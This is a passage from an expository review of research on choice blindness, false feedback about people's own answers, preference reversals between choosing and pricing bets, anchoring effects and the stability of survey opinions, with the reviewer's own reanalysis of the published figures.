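In an ordinary choice, a person picks A and believes they picked A. If they like A more afterwards, the cause could be the act of choosing, the belief, or something good they discovered about A while deciding. False feedback separates the belief from the other two causes, because a person who accepts the switched option has weighed both options and picked A, but believes they picked B. If the belief causes the change, they should come to like B more.

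Johansson and colleagues tested this with the card trick. Forty people chose one face from each of 15 pairs of women's faces and explained six of their choices, three of which the experimenter had switched. After each explanation, they rated the face they were holding and then the other one. They later chose again from all 15 pairs, with no switches, and then rated every face one at a time.

When the experimenter had not switched the faces, people chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a switch, they chose their original face again only 56.6% of the time. If they had not detected the switch, this fell to 43.8%, so they chose the face they had originally rejected more than half the time.

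The final ratings changed too. On a scale from 1 to 10, people on ordinary trials rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points higher than the other. On manipulated trials, the gap was only 0.2 points, mainly because people gave the rejected face a higher rating. As with the holiday destinations, believing they had chosen something seems to have raised people's opinion of it more than it lowered their opinion of the alternative.

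Johansson and colleagues also checked that Chen and Risen's artefact could not explain the result. The experimenter had switched three of the six choices, picked at random, so each participant was equally likely to be holding the left-hand or the right-hand face, whichever they had pointed to. Grouping the trials by the face participants held is therefore equivalent to assigning the faces at random. In the final ratings, people who had held the left-hand face rated it 0.9 points above the other, while people who had held the right-hand face rated that one 0.1 points higher (d = 0.73). This comparison includes the switches people detected, so differences between people who accept a switch and people who don't cannot bias it. But the researchers treated the 240 trials as if they came from 240 different people, which makes their results look more certain than they are.

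A person who explains a switched choice spends longer looking at the rejected face, and people often come to like things simply because they have seen more of them. To test this, Johansson and colleagues openly gave 20 people some of the faces they had rejected and asked them to look at each for ten seconds. These people chose their original face again in 78.3% of cases, compared with 88.3% when they had looked at the face they preferred. Another 20 people went through the card trick without any ratings, and they chose their original face again in 61.6% of cases after a switch and 83.3% without one.

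The results support a weaker claim than the researchers' conclusion that exposure cannot be the mechanism. Consistency was 10 percentage points lower when participants had looked longer at the rejected face, and about 22 points lower when the faces had been switched. Each percentage is based on 60 trials, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Exposure might explain none of the effect or much of it. Also, unlike people explaining a choice, participants who only looked at a face had no reason to search it for good points.

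### Two weeks later

Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, raised another objection to the ratings in the Lund experiment. Right after explaining a choice, participants always rated the face in their hand first. Anyone who lazily rated the first face higher would seem to have reversed their preference, and might then have stuck to those ratings in the final round. This could have exaggerated the changes in liking, but it cannot explain why people chose differently in the version of the card trick without ratings.

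Taya and colleagues therefore kept the ratings separate from the choices. In Singapore, 32 people chose between the faces in 20 pairs. For ten pairs they only made a choice, and for the other ten they also typed an explanation. In five of the pairs they explained, the computer showed them the face they had rejected. About six minutes later, they rated every face individually, in random order. Taya and colleagues then calculated how much higher people rated the face they had originally picked than the other one, in standard deviations of each person's own ratings. The table covers the 25 people who rated the faces again online 9 to 29 days later.

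| What happened after the choice | Gap minutes later | Gap about 16 days later |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| They explained the choice while looking at the face they had picked | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| They explained the choice while looking at the face they had rejected | 0.38 | 0.55 |

Minutes after the choices, false feedback had narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the chosen and rejected faces, and true feedback had widened it. The narrowing was smaller than in the Lund experiment, and on average people still preferred their original choice. They rated the rejected face higher in 23.8% of the switched pairs and 14.6% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

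At the follow-up, the three figures were practically the same. Later papers describe this as a test after one week, but the average interval was 16 days. More importantly, Taya and colleagues had explained the trick to everyone at the end of the first session. Sivén, Strandberg and colleagues (2016) point out in *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses* that this could be why the effect disappeared. The result shows that false feedback need not have a lasting effect once people know about it, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when nobody corrects the mistake.

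### Remembering the wrong choice

A person who chooses the same face twice may prefer it, or may just remember choosing it and want to be consistent. Someone who wrongly remembers choosing the other face may later choose that face for either reason.

Pärnamets, Hall and Johansson (2015), in *Memory distortions resulting from a choice blindness task*, tested these memories directly. They showed 37 students 36 pairs of faces on a screen for two seconds each and switched eight of their choices. After 15 minutes on an unrelated task, the students saw one face from each pair beside a new face made by blending one of the faces in the experiment with another. The students picked the face they recognised and said whether they had originally chosen it.

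Participants recognised the faces well, correctly identifying 89.1% after undetected switches, 92.5% after detected ones and 88.9% after ordinary trials. So a complete failure to take in the faces does not explain why people accepted the wrong one. But they were much worse at remembering which face they had chosen.

| Trials | Correct about whether they had chosen the face |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.1% |
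| Manipulated, all | 61.8% |
| Manipulated, detected | 72.6% |
| Manipulated, undetected | 43.6% |

Pärnamets and colleagues stress that 43.6% accuracy is worse than guessing, but with only about 110 undetected switches, the shortfall from 50% could easily be chance. If everyone had believed the false record as firmly as people normally remember a real choice, they would have been right only about 22% of the time. The actual figure lies between 22% and the normal 78%, as it would if some people believed the false record while others remembered correctly or guessed.

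People with a poor memory of their choice are more likely to miss a switch, so comparing detected with undetected switches exaggerates the feedback's effect on memory. It is safer to compare all manipulated trials with all ordinary ones, because the computer switched choices at random. In that comparison, false feedback lowered accuracy by about 16 percentage points.

An earlier experiment with ratings of sympathetic faces found that people seldom mistook a false rating for their original one. A choice may be easier to misremember than a rating because there are only two possibilities and both faces are familiar. Choosing with a partner does not seem to prevent the problem. Pärnamets and colleagues describe another experiment, in which pairs who jointly chose between possible flatmates were also more likely to change their choice after false feedback.

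### Political answers a week later

Strandberg and colleagues used political statements in their 2018 experiments, and waited until after the last survey to tell participants about the trick.

The first experiment included 140 people recruited on the Lund University campus. Each participant used a tablet to mark how far they agreed with 12 policy proposals, such as returning responsibility for Sweden's schools from local councils to the state. They also marked how confident they were. The experimenter then went through four of the answers with them. The tablet had moved two of these across the midline of the 100-point scale, to a random position between 15 and 35 or between 65 and 85. Participants could change any answer by pressing a button.

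Half of the participants only had to acknowledge their answers, by reading out the statement and saying where their mark was and whether it meant they agreed. The other half also had to explain why they held that opinion. A few minutes later, everyone answered the same statements again on paper, mixed with new ones, and did so once more after about six days.

The second experiment repeated this procedure with 232 people. Participants corrected 48.4% of the altered answers in the first experiment and 50.4% in the second. The table shows how many answers ended up on the opposite side of the midline from where participants first put them. The last row, which the researchers do not report, is the average of their figures for accepted and corrected answers, weighted by the share of answers in each group.

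| Answers on the other side of the midline | Exp. 1, minutes later | Exp. 1, a week later | Exp. 2, minutes later | Exp. 2, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not altered | 11% | 12% | 13% | 17% |
| Altered and corrected | 10% | 10% | 6% | 8% |
| Altered and accepted | 73% | 41% | 67% | 47% |
| All altered answers | 43% | 26% | 36% | 27% |

After a week, 41% of the altered answers that participants had accepted were still on the opposite side from their original answers, compared with 12% of unaltered answers. This difference does not measure the effect of the false feedback, because participants decided for themselves which altered answers to accept. In the first experiment, they had been less confident about the answers they went on to accept (56 out of 100) than about the ones they corrected (70), and people often change their minds about answers they are less sure of even without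 false feedback.

A form of Chen and Risen's problem also arises here. Imagine a woman who is almost neutral about a proposal, at 48, but carelessly marks 62. The tablet moves her mark to 30, and she accepts it because it doesn't look badly wrong. A week later, she marks 48, so her answer has crossed the midline without any change in her opinion. Someone who also marked 62 but whose real opinion was 76 would be more likely to object to the 30. The people who accept altered answers may therefore be disproportionately those whose first answers overstated their opinions.

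The tablet selected the altered statements at random, so comparing all altered answers with all unaltered ones avoids both problems. On a 100 mm line, altered answers in the first experiment moved 12.8 mm further towards the false position within minutes. After a week, the difference had shrunk to 4.6 mm. In the second experiment, it was 12.1 mm at first and 7.3 mm after a week. By the same comparison, after a week false feedback had raised the share of answers on the other side of the midline by about 14 percentage points in the first experiment and 10 in the second.

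These averages include answers that people corrected. If false feedback had no effect at all on corrected answers, then accepted answers must account for the whole difference, and the average effect on an accepted answer in the first experiment was

12.8 / 0.516 ≈ 25 mm

within minutes, and 4.6 / 0.516 ≈ 9 mm after a week. The same calculation for the second experiment gives about 24 mm and 15 mm. Accepted answers in the first experiment actually moved about 24 mm from their original position at first and 13 mm after a week. Selection therefore explains little of the immediate shift, but it may explain part of what seemed to remain a week later.

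Strandberg and colleagues compare the 10 to 20 mm shift in accepted answers after a week with the result of an American experiment on door-to-door canvassing, in which a ten-minute conversation changed attitudes towards transgender people by about 10 points out of 100. The canvassing average includes people who were not persuaded, so it is fairer to compare it with the average shifts across all altered answers, which were 4.6 and 7.3 mm. These shifts are still notable, given that the intervention consists of showing someone a misplaced mark.

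The paper survey in the first session makes it harder to tell what lasted. Participants who gave a shifted answer on paper may have simply remembered and repeated it a week later, and that answer was one they really had written. According to Sivén and colleagues, the experimenter also said that the paper survey was meant to compare electronic and paper answers, which may have encouraged people to reproduce what they thought they had put on the tablet. A group that skipped the first paper survey would show how much of the shift remains without it.

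On average, unaltered answers moved only one or two millimetres towards the midline. Strandberg and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had stable attitudes. The claim holds for the group, but individuals were less consistent, since 12% to 17% of their unaltered answers changed sides within a week.

### What explaining an answer adds

Strandberg and colleagues expected false answers to have more effect on people who argued for them. Their paper's summary reports a "considerably larger" effect in the group that gave reasons, but this is true only of accepted answers. Among those, people who explained the answers moved 9.6 mm further in the first experiment and 10.5 mm further in the second than people who only acknowledged them. Across all altered answers, the differences were 3.0 mm and 3.4 mm, and neither was statistically reliable. The researchers estimated from both experiments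 combined that, after a week, accepted answers were still about 20 mm from their original position if people had explained them, and about 10 mm if they had only acknowledged them.

The two results differ partly because people who had to explain their answers corrected more of them. Looking for reasons seems to help some people realise that an answer is wrong. Because of these extra corrections, the accepted answers in the two groups are no longer comparable, even though the researchers assigned people to the groups at random. If explaining exposes the errors that clash with firm opinions, the answers still accepted will tend to come from people whose opinions are easier to change.

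We can estimate how much this matters. In the first experiment, people accepted 56.4% of the altered answers when they only acknowledged them and 46.7% when they explained them. Accepted answers in the first group moved about 19.6 mm within minutes. Suppose explaining did nothing except expose errors in answers that would not have moved at all. The average for the remaining answers would then rise to

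19.6 × 56.4 / 46.7 ≈ 23.7 mm,

an increase of about 4 mm, compared with the nearly 10 mm that the researchers observed. So giving reasons probably does strengthen the effect, unless the extra corrections removed answers that would have moved away from the false position. The estimates are imprecise enough that the true benefit could be small.

In the second experiment, people spent between 36 seconds and just over four minutes on their explanations, but the time they spent made no difference to how far their accepted answers moved. Longer explanations might be expected to have more effect if people are persuaded by their own arguments. Strandberg suggests in his thesis that committing oneself aloud matters more than how much one argues. Time is a crude measure of argument, though, because a person can say one convincing thing quickly or ramble for two minutes.

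When people corrected an answer, taking longer did go with a slightly larger shift towards the false position. The researchers had noticed that these participants often began to defend the false answer before backtracking. Their own half-finished arguments may have influenced them, or they may have taken longer because they were already less sure.

### Why would a false answer change a real preference?

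The traditional explanation is dissonance reduction. A person who opposes a tax but sees a record showing that they support it faces a conflict, which they can resolve by correcting the record or changing their opinion. Strandberg objects that the theory requires discomfort, and that hundreds of interviews gave no sign that participants commonly felt any. Johansson and colleagues rejected dissonance on similar grounds, citing early evidence that people's pupil responses were normal when they accepted a switch. Later work in Tübingen weakened this argument by finding that people's pupils were wider after switches they did not report, although wider pupils need not be a sign of discomfort.

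The Lund researchers prefer Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, which he proposed in the 1960s as an alternative to dissonance. Bem argued that when people have only weak or ambiguous inner evidence of what they think, they infer it from their own behaviour, much as an observer would. Someone who sees a mark in favour of a tax and believes they made it reasonably concludes that they support the tax, even though the evidence is false. This explanation doesn't require them to feel any discomfort.

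Strandberg and colleagues suggest that a participant may combine the original answer with the false one, so that

new answer = w × false answer + (1 − w) × original answer,

where w is the weight the person gives to the false answer. If we turn every scale the same way round, original answers in the first experiment averaged about 73 and false ones about 25, a distance of 48 points. Accepted answers moved 24 points within minutes, which gives w = 0.5, and 13 points after a week, which gives w ≈ 0.27. The real weights are probably somewhat higher, because people tend to accept alterations to milder answers, which had less far to move. The average also cannot show whether each person compromised between the two positions, or whether half of them adopted the false answer completely and the other half went back to their own.

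Self-perception theory predicts that people rely most on their apparent choices when they have little inner evidence of their own attitudes. As predicted, less confident people accepted more false answers. But confidence did not predict how far opinions later moved, which is harder to explain if people weigh the answers they appear to have given against their own sense of what they think.

Another possibility is that people persuade themselves with their own arguments. In 1954, Irving Janis and Bert King asked people to argue for predictions, such as how many cinemas would still be open in three years, and found that those who argued for a prediction moved closer to it than those who listened. Participants in such experiments know they are defending an assigned position, whereas people who accept a false answer believe it is their own. Self-persuasion could explain why accepted answers shifted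 more when people gave reasons, and why people in Singapore preferred a face more strongly after explaining a genuine choice of it. But it cannot be the full explanation, because accepted answers moved by more than 16 mm even when people only acknowledged them.

False memory could also contribute. Elizabeth Loftus and others have shown that misleading information can become part of what people remember about an event. The students who misremembered which face they had chosen may have made a similar mistake about their own behaviour. Linda Henkel and Mara Mather found in 2007 that people who wrongly believed they had chosen an option a week earlier credited it with more good features, as people normally do with options they did choose.

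False memory and self-perception are compatible explanations, since a person has to believe they gave an answer before they can infer anything from it. Someone who only misremembers will repeat the false answer when asked the same question again, but has no reason to change their mind about anything else. If they also draw a conclusion about their own views, they may answer related questions differently, as Swedish voters did when false policy answers shifted their voting intentions. The 2018 experiments cannot distinguish the two explanations, because the researchers asked participants for their current opinion but not what they remembered answering. Asking for both would show whether people who remember their first answer correctly still hold a different opinion afterward.

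If people infer their preferences from what they believe they chose, their preferences can change without anyone tricking them. Johansson and colleagues describe a person who prefers A but picks B by mistake or on a whim. The person sees that they picked B, concludes that they like it, and picks it again next time. Nobody knows how often this happens outside the laboratory, because people have no reason to notice when it happens to them.

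## How the way of asking changes prices and choices

A person's answer can depend on how the question is asked, even when nobody tampers with the answer afterwards. The best-known evidence comes from studies of gambles, in which researchers ask people which of two bets they prefer, then ask what each bet is worth to them, and check whether the two answers agree.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

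Suppose someone can play one of two bets. The safe bet pays $4 with a probability of 35/36 and otherwise loses $1. The long shot pays $16 with a probability of 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50. Their expected values, meaning the average result over many plays, are almost the same:

Safe bet: (35/36 × $4) − (1/36 × $1) ≈ $3.86

Long shot: (11/36 × $16) − (25/36 × $1.50) ≈ $3.85

A person could reasonably prefer either a safe bet or a long shot. Whichever they prefer should be worth more to them, so they should give it the higher price. Preference reversal is the tendency to choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

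Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, predicted this pattern because their earlier work suggested that people look mainly at the probabilities when they choose and at the money when they name a price. In their first experiment, 173 male students chose between pairs of imaginary bets. After about an hour of other work, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of these students, 127 (73%) gave the long shot the higher price in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet.

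In a second experiment, students named the most they would pay for each bet. In a third, 14 students played for real money. The bets were like the pair above, but in points that the experimenter later converted to cash. To encourage honest prices, the experimenter spun a roulette wheel to set a counteroffer. If the counteroffer was at least as high as the student's price, the experimenter bought the bet for that amount. Otherwise, the student played the bet. The student's price determines only whether the sale happens, not how much they receive, so they do best by stating what the bet is really worth to them. Economists call this the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure.

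The table gives the reversal rates implied by the published proportions.

| Experiment | After choosing the safe bet, priced the long shot higher | After choosing the long shot, priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 83% | 6% |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 51% | 27% |
| Selling prices, real bets | 56% | 11% |

Some reversals must be plain mistakes. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether mistakes could explain them all by supposing that a proportion p of people truly prefer the safe bet in both tasks, and that everyone sometimes gives the wrong answer. Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet wins both the choice and the higher price, d the share in which the long shot wins both, and b and c the shares of the two kinds of reversal. The model then requires that

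p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The first experiment gives a value of about 0.29 for p(1 − p), which can never exceed 0.25. The closest fit is p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common, however careless people are. But one made up 42.5% of all cases and the other 3.1%. Indifference doesn't explain the reversals either, because students felt as strongly about the choices they later reversed as about the others.

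Lichtenstein and Slovic also published part of an interview with a student who had chosen the safe bet all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot at 500, 650 and finally 550. Someone could in principle exploit him with a "money pump" by selling him the long shot for 550 points, letting him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He would be 150 points poorer and own neither bet. This might not work, because 550 was his selling price and people usually ask more for a bet than they would pay for it.

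The researchers interviewed 11 of the 14 students in the third experiment and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that both answers reflected their true feelings. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same reversals outside the student population, among the patrons of a Las Vegas casino.

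### Two economists try to explain it away

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott thought the effect might disappear under proper conditions. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they described their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible explanations, including weak incentives, confusion, and a habit of asking more than a thing is worth when selling it. Another was that the experimenters had been psychologists, whom participants might suspect of deceiving them.

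The researchers used the pair of bets described above, along with five others. Some participants received a flat fee, while others played for real money. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% of those on a flat fee and 70% of those playing for real money put a higher price on the long shot. The opposite reversal occurred only about a tenth of the time in both groups. In another experiment, the researchers avoided mentioning selling and asked what amount of money would be exactly as good as the bet, but the reversals persisted.

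These figures are doubtful evidence that incentives made the effect stronger, though economists often cite them as such. The 70% is based only on cases where people chose the safe bet, and people playing for money chose it less often. As a share of all the pairs, reversals of the predicted kind made up about 27% without incentives and 25% with them, so it is more accurate to say that incentives made no difference.

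### Are the choices or the prices out of line?

A reversal might mean that a person's preferences are circular, or that one of the two ways of asking distorts the answer. The pricing procedure also raised a technical worry, because it rewards honest prices only if people treat a gamble over gambles as standard theory says they should. A person who violates that part of the theory could appear to reverse a preference that is consistent.

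*The causes of preference reversal* (Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, 1990) separated these possibilities by offering a sum of cash between the two prices as a third option. Suppose a woman chooses the safe bet over the long shot, but prices the safe bet at $3.50 and the long shot at $5. The researchers also ask her to choose between each bet and $4. If she takes the $4 over the long shot, her $5 price was too high, judged by her own choices. The table shows how often each pattern occurred among reversals of this kind.

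| Choices between each bet and the cash | Explanation | Share of reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Cash over both bets | Long shot priced too high | 65.5% |
| Safe bet over cash, cash over long shot | Long shot priced too high and safe bet too low | 18.4% |
| Both bets over cash | Safe bet priced too low | 6.1% |
| Long shot over cash, cash over safe bet | Choices go round in a circle | 10.0% |

People priced the long shot too high in about 84% of the reversals, and circular preferences explained only a tenth of them. The researchers avoided the technical problem by using the stated prices only to work out which of two bets a person valued more, then letting the person play that bet. Procedure invariance fails because people rank the same bets differently when choosing than when pricing.

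Tversky and colleagues attribute the high prices to scale compatibility, the tendency to give more weight to information expressed in the same units as the answer. Prices and prizes are both in dollars, but a probability has to be converted. Lichtenstein and Slovic had proposed a similar explanation, that people pricing an attractive bet start from the amount to win and don't adjust down far enough. In their second experiment, the ratio of the two prizes predicted which bet people priced higher (r = 0.55) but not which they chose (r = −0.03). One student said in the interviews that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points when bidding.

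"Too high" here means only that a price disagrees with a choice. The experiment cannot show that choices reveal what people really want, and a person who usually sells bets might consider the price the better guide. Later explanations also give random error a larger role. Collins and James (2015) explain reversals by combining the effect of the response mode (whether people choose or set a price) with some randomness in their choices.

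### Prices that begin with an arbitrary number

People asked to name a price may also not know where to start. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product for that amount. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing they might have to buy something.

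The digits had nothing to do with the products, but they affected the prices students offered. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth. The correlation between digits and price ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness. An irrelevant number, or "anchor", moves the first valuation, and later valuations stay in a sensible order relative to it.

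They argue that this happens because people have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a shopper would pay anything from $5 to $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine. If someone asks whether she would pay $25, her range doesn't determine the answer, but she has to give one. If she says yes, she sets a precedent that a better bottle must be worth more than $25, and her later prices will look as though they came from a fixed set of values.

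Buyers who are unsure how much they will enjoy a product might treat the number as a clue, so the researchers used an unpleasant noise that people heard before pricing it. In one experiment with 132 people, they asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, asked others about 50 cents, and asked the rest neither question. Everyone then named the payment they would require for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and heard the noise whenever a randomly drawn payment exceeded their price. Those who had considered 50 cents wanted about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10. Both groups wanted more for longer noises. The gap between them did not close reliably over nine trials.

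The first anchor seems to matter most. In a further experiment, one group considered 10, 50 and then 90 cents for three different noises, while another group considered the same amounts in reverse order. For the last noise, the group that started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents on average, even though it had just considered 90, while the group that started at 90 cents asked for 63. If people had treated each anchor as a new clue about the value of the noise, the latest one should have counted for at least as much as the first.

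In a version with longer noises and social security numbers as anchors, people with high numbers demanded $5.76 on average and people with low numbers $3.55. But when they then ranked a noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off, the two groups ranked it about the same. They seem to have known how much they disliked the noise compared with other annoyances but been unsure how to express that in dollars.

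*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (2005), by the same researchers, argues that even whether people see an experience as good or bad may be open to influence. The title refers to Mark Twain's character, who gets his friends to pay to whitewash a fence. Students who were first asked whether they would pay to hear a poetry reading went on to offer money for it, while students who were first asked whether they would attend if they were paid went on to demand payment. Both groups named larger sums for longer readings.

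### Weaker results in later experiments

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, tried to reproduce the result with consumer goods. (WTP is willingness to pay, and WTA is willingness to accept, the lowest price at which a person would sell.) In their first experiment, students at the University of California, Los Angeles generated random numbers on a computer, then named selling prices for six products. Among the 79 students analyzed, the correlations between number and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21. They averaged 0.01, compared with 0.39 for the six correlations in the original study.

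People with the highest numbers did ask higher prices than people with the lowest for all six products, which the researchers considered unlikely without anchoring. But the same people priced every product, so a few participants with expensive tastes in the top group could have raised several averages together. In a second experiment, which used buying prices, the top group offered less than the bottom group for five of the six products. A third experiment left out the explanation of the pricing procedure, but the effect did not return. A fourth found no anchoring in lottery prices.

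Fudenberg and colleagues ran their experiment in a laboratory with different students, whereas the original took place in the opening class of a market research course. They accept that these changes might explain the different results, but an effect that depends on such details is not very robust.

Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with annoying noises in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014), and also found weaker anchoring. They used the result to argue for caution about new findings in general. If researchers test a hypothesis with a prior probability π of being true, and their experiment has a probability k of detecting a real effect, then after one significant result at the 5% level the probability that the effect is real is

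kπ / (kπ + 0.05(1 − π)).

With π = 0.1 and k = 0.8, this comes to 64%. A successful replication of the same quality would raise it to about 97%, and a failed one would lower it to about 27%. The argument is sound but fits this case imperfectly, because several of the original results were far stronger than the 5% threshold requires. Pure luck is therefore a less likely explanation than some difference in the participants or the procedure.

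*Anchoring in Economics* (2021), a meta-analysis by Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, combined studies of buying and selling prices and found that anchoring had a moderate effect on average. Arbitrary numbers probably influence prices, but the threefold differences in the original classroom experiment are a poor guide to the size of the effect. Anchoring occurs much more reliably when people estimate facts, such as the height of a mountain. This may be because people have more information to draw on when they decide what they would pay for chocolate.

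### Which reasons come to mind first

In their 2006 book *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote that people need to construct a preference when part of the decision is unfamiliar, when their known preferences conflict over the options, or when it is hard to turn feelings into a number. They did not conclude that people have no preferences until someone asks. A person who hates liquorice, for example, can refuse it without constructing a preference. The pair of bets makes construction likely because people must weigh a better chance of winning against a bigger prize, and then put a price on each bet.

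Query theory describes how such a construction might work. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in *Aspects of Endowment* (2007) to explain the endowment effect, in which people demand more for something they own than others would give up to get it. In a typical experiment, researchers give some people a mug and ask what they would sell it for, and ask others to choose between a mug and various sums of money. Sellers often demand about twice the sum at which choosers start to prefer the money.

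Suppose a seller and a chooser both know that the mug is handsome and that they already have plenty of mugs. According to query theory, they search their memories for one kind of reason at a time. The seller starts with reasons to keep the mug, and the chooser with reasons to take the money. Recalling one set of reasons makes the other harder to retrieve, so each person recalls more of the reasons they looked for first, and they value the mug differently despite having similar memories.

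Johnson and colleagues asked people to type their thoughts as they decided, and measured the order with the score

2(M₋ − M₊) / n,

where n is the number of thoughts, M₊ is the median position in the list of thoughts that favour the mug, and M₋ is the median position of those against it. If someone lists three points in favour and then two against, the medians are 2 and 4.5, and the score is 2(4.5 − 2)/5 = 1, the maximum. If all the points against come first, the score is −1. Sellers tended to list reasons in the mug's favour earlier than choosers did, and the thoughts people listed predicted their prices.

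That correlation is weak evidence on its own. People who have accepted a switched face can give fluent reasons for it, so someone who has already settled on a high price might well produce reasons to match. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which the researchers told people which reasons to list first. When sellers had to list the mug's drawbacks first and choosers its advantages, the gap between their prices disappeared. Changing the order also produced a similar gap between people who didn't own the mug. The instructions may have hinted at what the researchers expected, but the results show that the order of reasons can affect a price.

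### Do people discover their preferences?

Plott, who had set out to discredit preference reversal and ended up confirming it, offered a different defence of stable preferences in 1996. Under his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to find out what they are. He argued that people's early answers are impulsive and depend on irrelevant details. With experience, people come to choose what they want, and eventually they also take account of how others will behave.

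This predicts that reversals will fade when people take part in a market repeatedly. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, compared ordinary pricing with auctions and varied the incentives, repetition and feedback. After several rounds of one kind of auction, reversals in the usual direction were no longer more common than reversals in the opposite direction. Reversals had remained common when Lichtenstein and Slovic let their students reconsider each answer twice without a market.

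It is less clear what the auctions taught people. Ariely and colleagues point out that Grether and Cox's participants adjusted their bids in response to the previous market price. Someone who copies the market will stop overpricing long shots if the others do, without learning anything about their own taste for risk. Ariely and colleagues tested this by having groups of six to eight people bid for payments to listen to the noise. Some groups had first considered 10 cents and others a dollar. Bids within each group grew closer together, but the gap between low-anchor and high-anchor groups did not close. Winners received an average of 8 cents per noise in the low-anchor groups and 59 cents in the high-anchor groups. A market can therefore lead people to agree on an arbitrary price.

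List's *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?* (2003) provides better evidence for discovery, because he studied people with years of practice. At a sports card show, he gave each participant one of two collectibles of similar value at random and offered to exchange it for the other. If owning an item made no difference, about half should have accepted. About 45% of professional dealers did, compared with about 23% of ordinary visitors, and visitors who traded often behaved much like dealers. Part of this difference may arise because people who are reluctant to give up their possessions avoid becoming traders. List ran a further test to separate this from the effect of experience, and concluded that experience played a significant part.

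The dealers may still not have discovered how much they liked the collectibles. A dealer who plans to resell an item cares about its market value, which doesn't depend on which item he is holding. Experience could also have taught people a rule, such as "don't get attached to stock", which would make their trades more consistent whatever their tastes.

Itamar Simonson defended a different kind of stability in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). He accepted that context often shapes a choice, but argued that people also have inherent preferences, which can lie dormant until a person experiences the right thing. A shopper may pick the medium pillow because it seems a compromise between soft and firm. After a week of sleeping on it, though, whether it suits their neck will matter more than the label. People can likewise take to a new product that they could not have described, let alone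 priced, before it existed.

Simonson distinguishes choosing an item from living with it. Most experiments on construction end when the person answers, so they provide little evidence about the second. The idea of inherent preferences would explain nothing if we could credit people with whatever taste they ended up having. It is testable only if it predicts that people who start from different questions or first purchases will come to like the same things after enough experience. The similar rankings of the annoying noise support the idea, but the persistent difference in prices counts against it, at least for the monetary value people put on the noise.

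### A different answer or a false record

In a preference reversal, the person really gives both of the conflicting answers. They conflict because one question asks for a choice and the other for a price, so the reversal is a failure of invariance. In choice blindness, the person answers only one question and then fails to reject a false record of that answer, which is a failure of recognition or, if they notice and say nothing, of reporting.

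In the experiment with real bets, before the final round, the experimenter correctly reminded each student which bet they had chosen earlier, and later what prices they had named, and encouraged them to change any answer that didn't reflect their feelings. Many still chose one bet and priced the other higher. Reading people's answers back to them would not have revealed this inconsistency, and neither would repeating a single question year after year, as opinion surveys do.

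The two lines of research overlap most in studying how an early answer influences later ones. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) discusses coherent arbitrariness as a way an arbitrary influence can persist through a long series of decisions. The shopper who agrees to pay $25 for wine did make that decision, even if an irrelevant number prompted it, while someone who accepts a switched face builds on a decision they never made. An experiment could combine the two by asking people whether they would pay an arbitrary price and then telling some of them that they had given the opposite answer. If the prices they later offered followed the false answer, believing they had made a decision would be part of why an anchor lasts.

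## What lasts when single answers change

People often give different answers when interviewers repeat a survey question months later, even though nobody has tampered with their earlier answers. In January 1980, interviewers asked a sample of Americans whether the country should try hard to get along with Russia or whether that would be a mistake, then asked them again in June. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, report that only 45% to 55% of people typically repeat their answer to questions like this, compared with about 30% who would do so by chance.

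Most of the people who changed their answers moved into or out of the middle of the scale, or started or stopped being unsure, rather than switching sides. Across the whole sample, 13% switched sides on Russia and 10% on whether the government should cut its services. But many people took no side on at least one of the two occasions. Among those who took a side both times, about a quarter switched on Russia and a fifth on services.

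People's answers to ordinary political survey questions therefore often change when they are asked again, even without a magic trick. Political scientists have disagreed since the 1960s about whether this is because people's opinions are unstable or because survey questions measure them badly.

### Missing, mixed or badly measured opinions

Philip Converse started the dispute in 1964 with a study that followed the same Americans for four years. On a typical policy question, about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with 10 in 20 if they had answered at random. Answers from four years earlier predicted people's current answers just as accurately as answers from two years earlier. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the older answers should have been less accurate.

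Converse concluded that some people have a fixed opinion on an issue, while many others have none and politely pick an answer almost at random. If a share s of people have fixed opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, the share on the same side twice is

s + (1 − s)/2.

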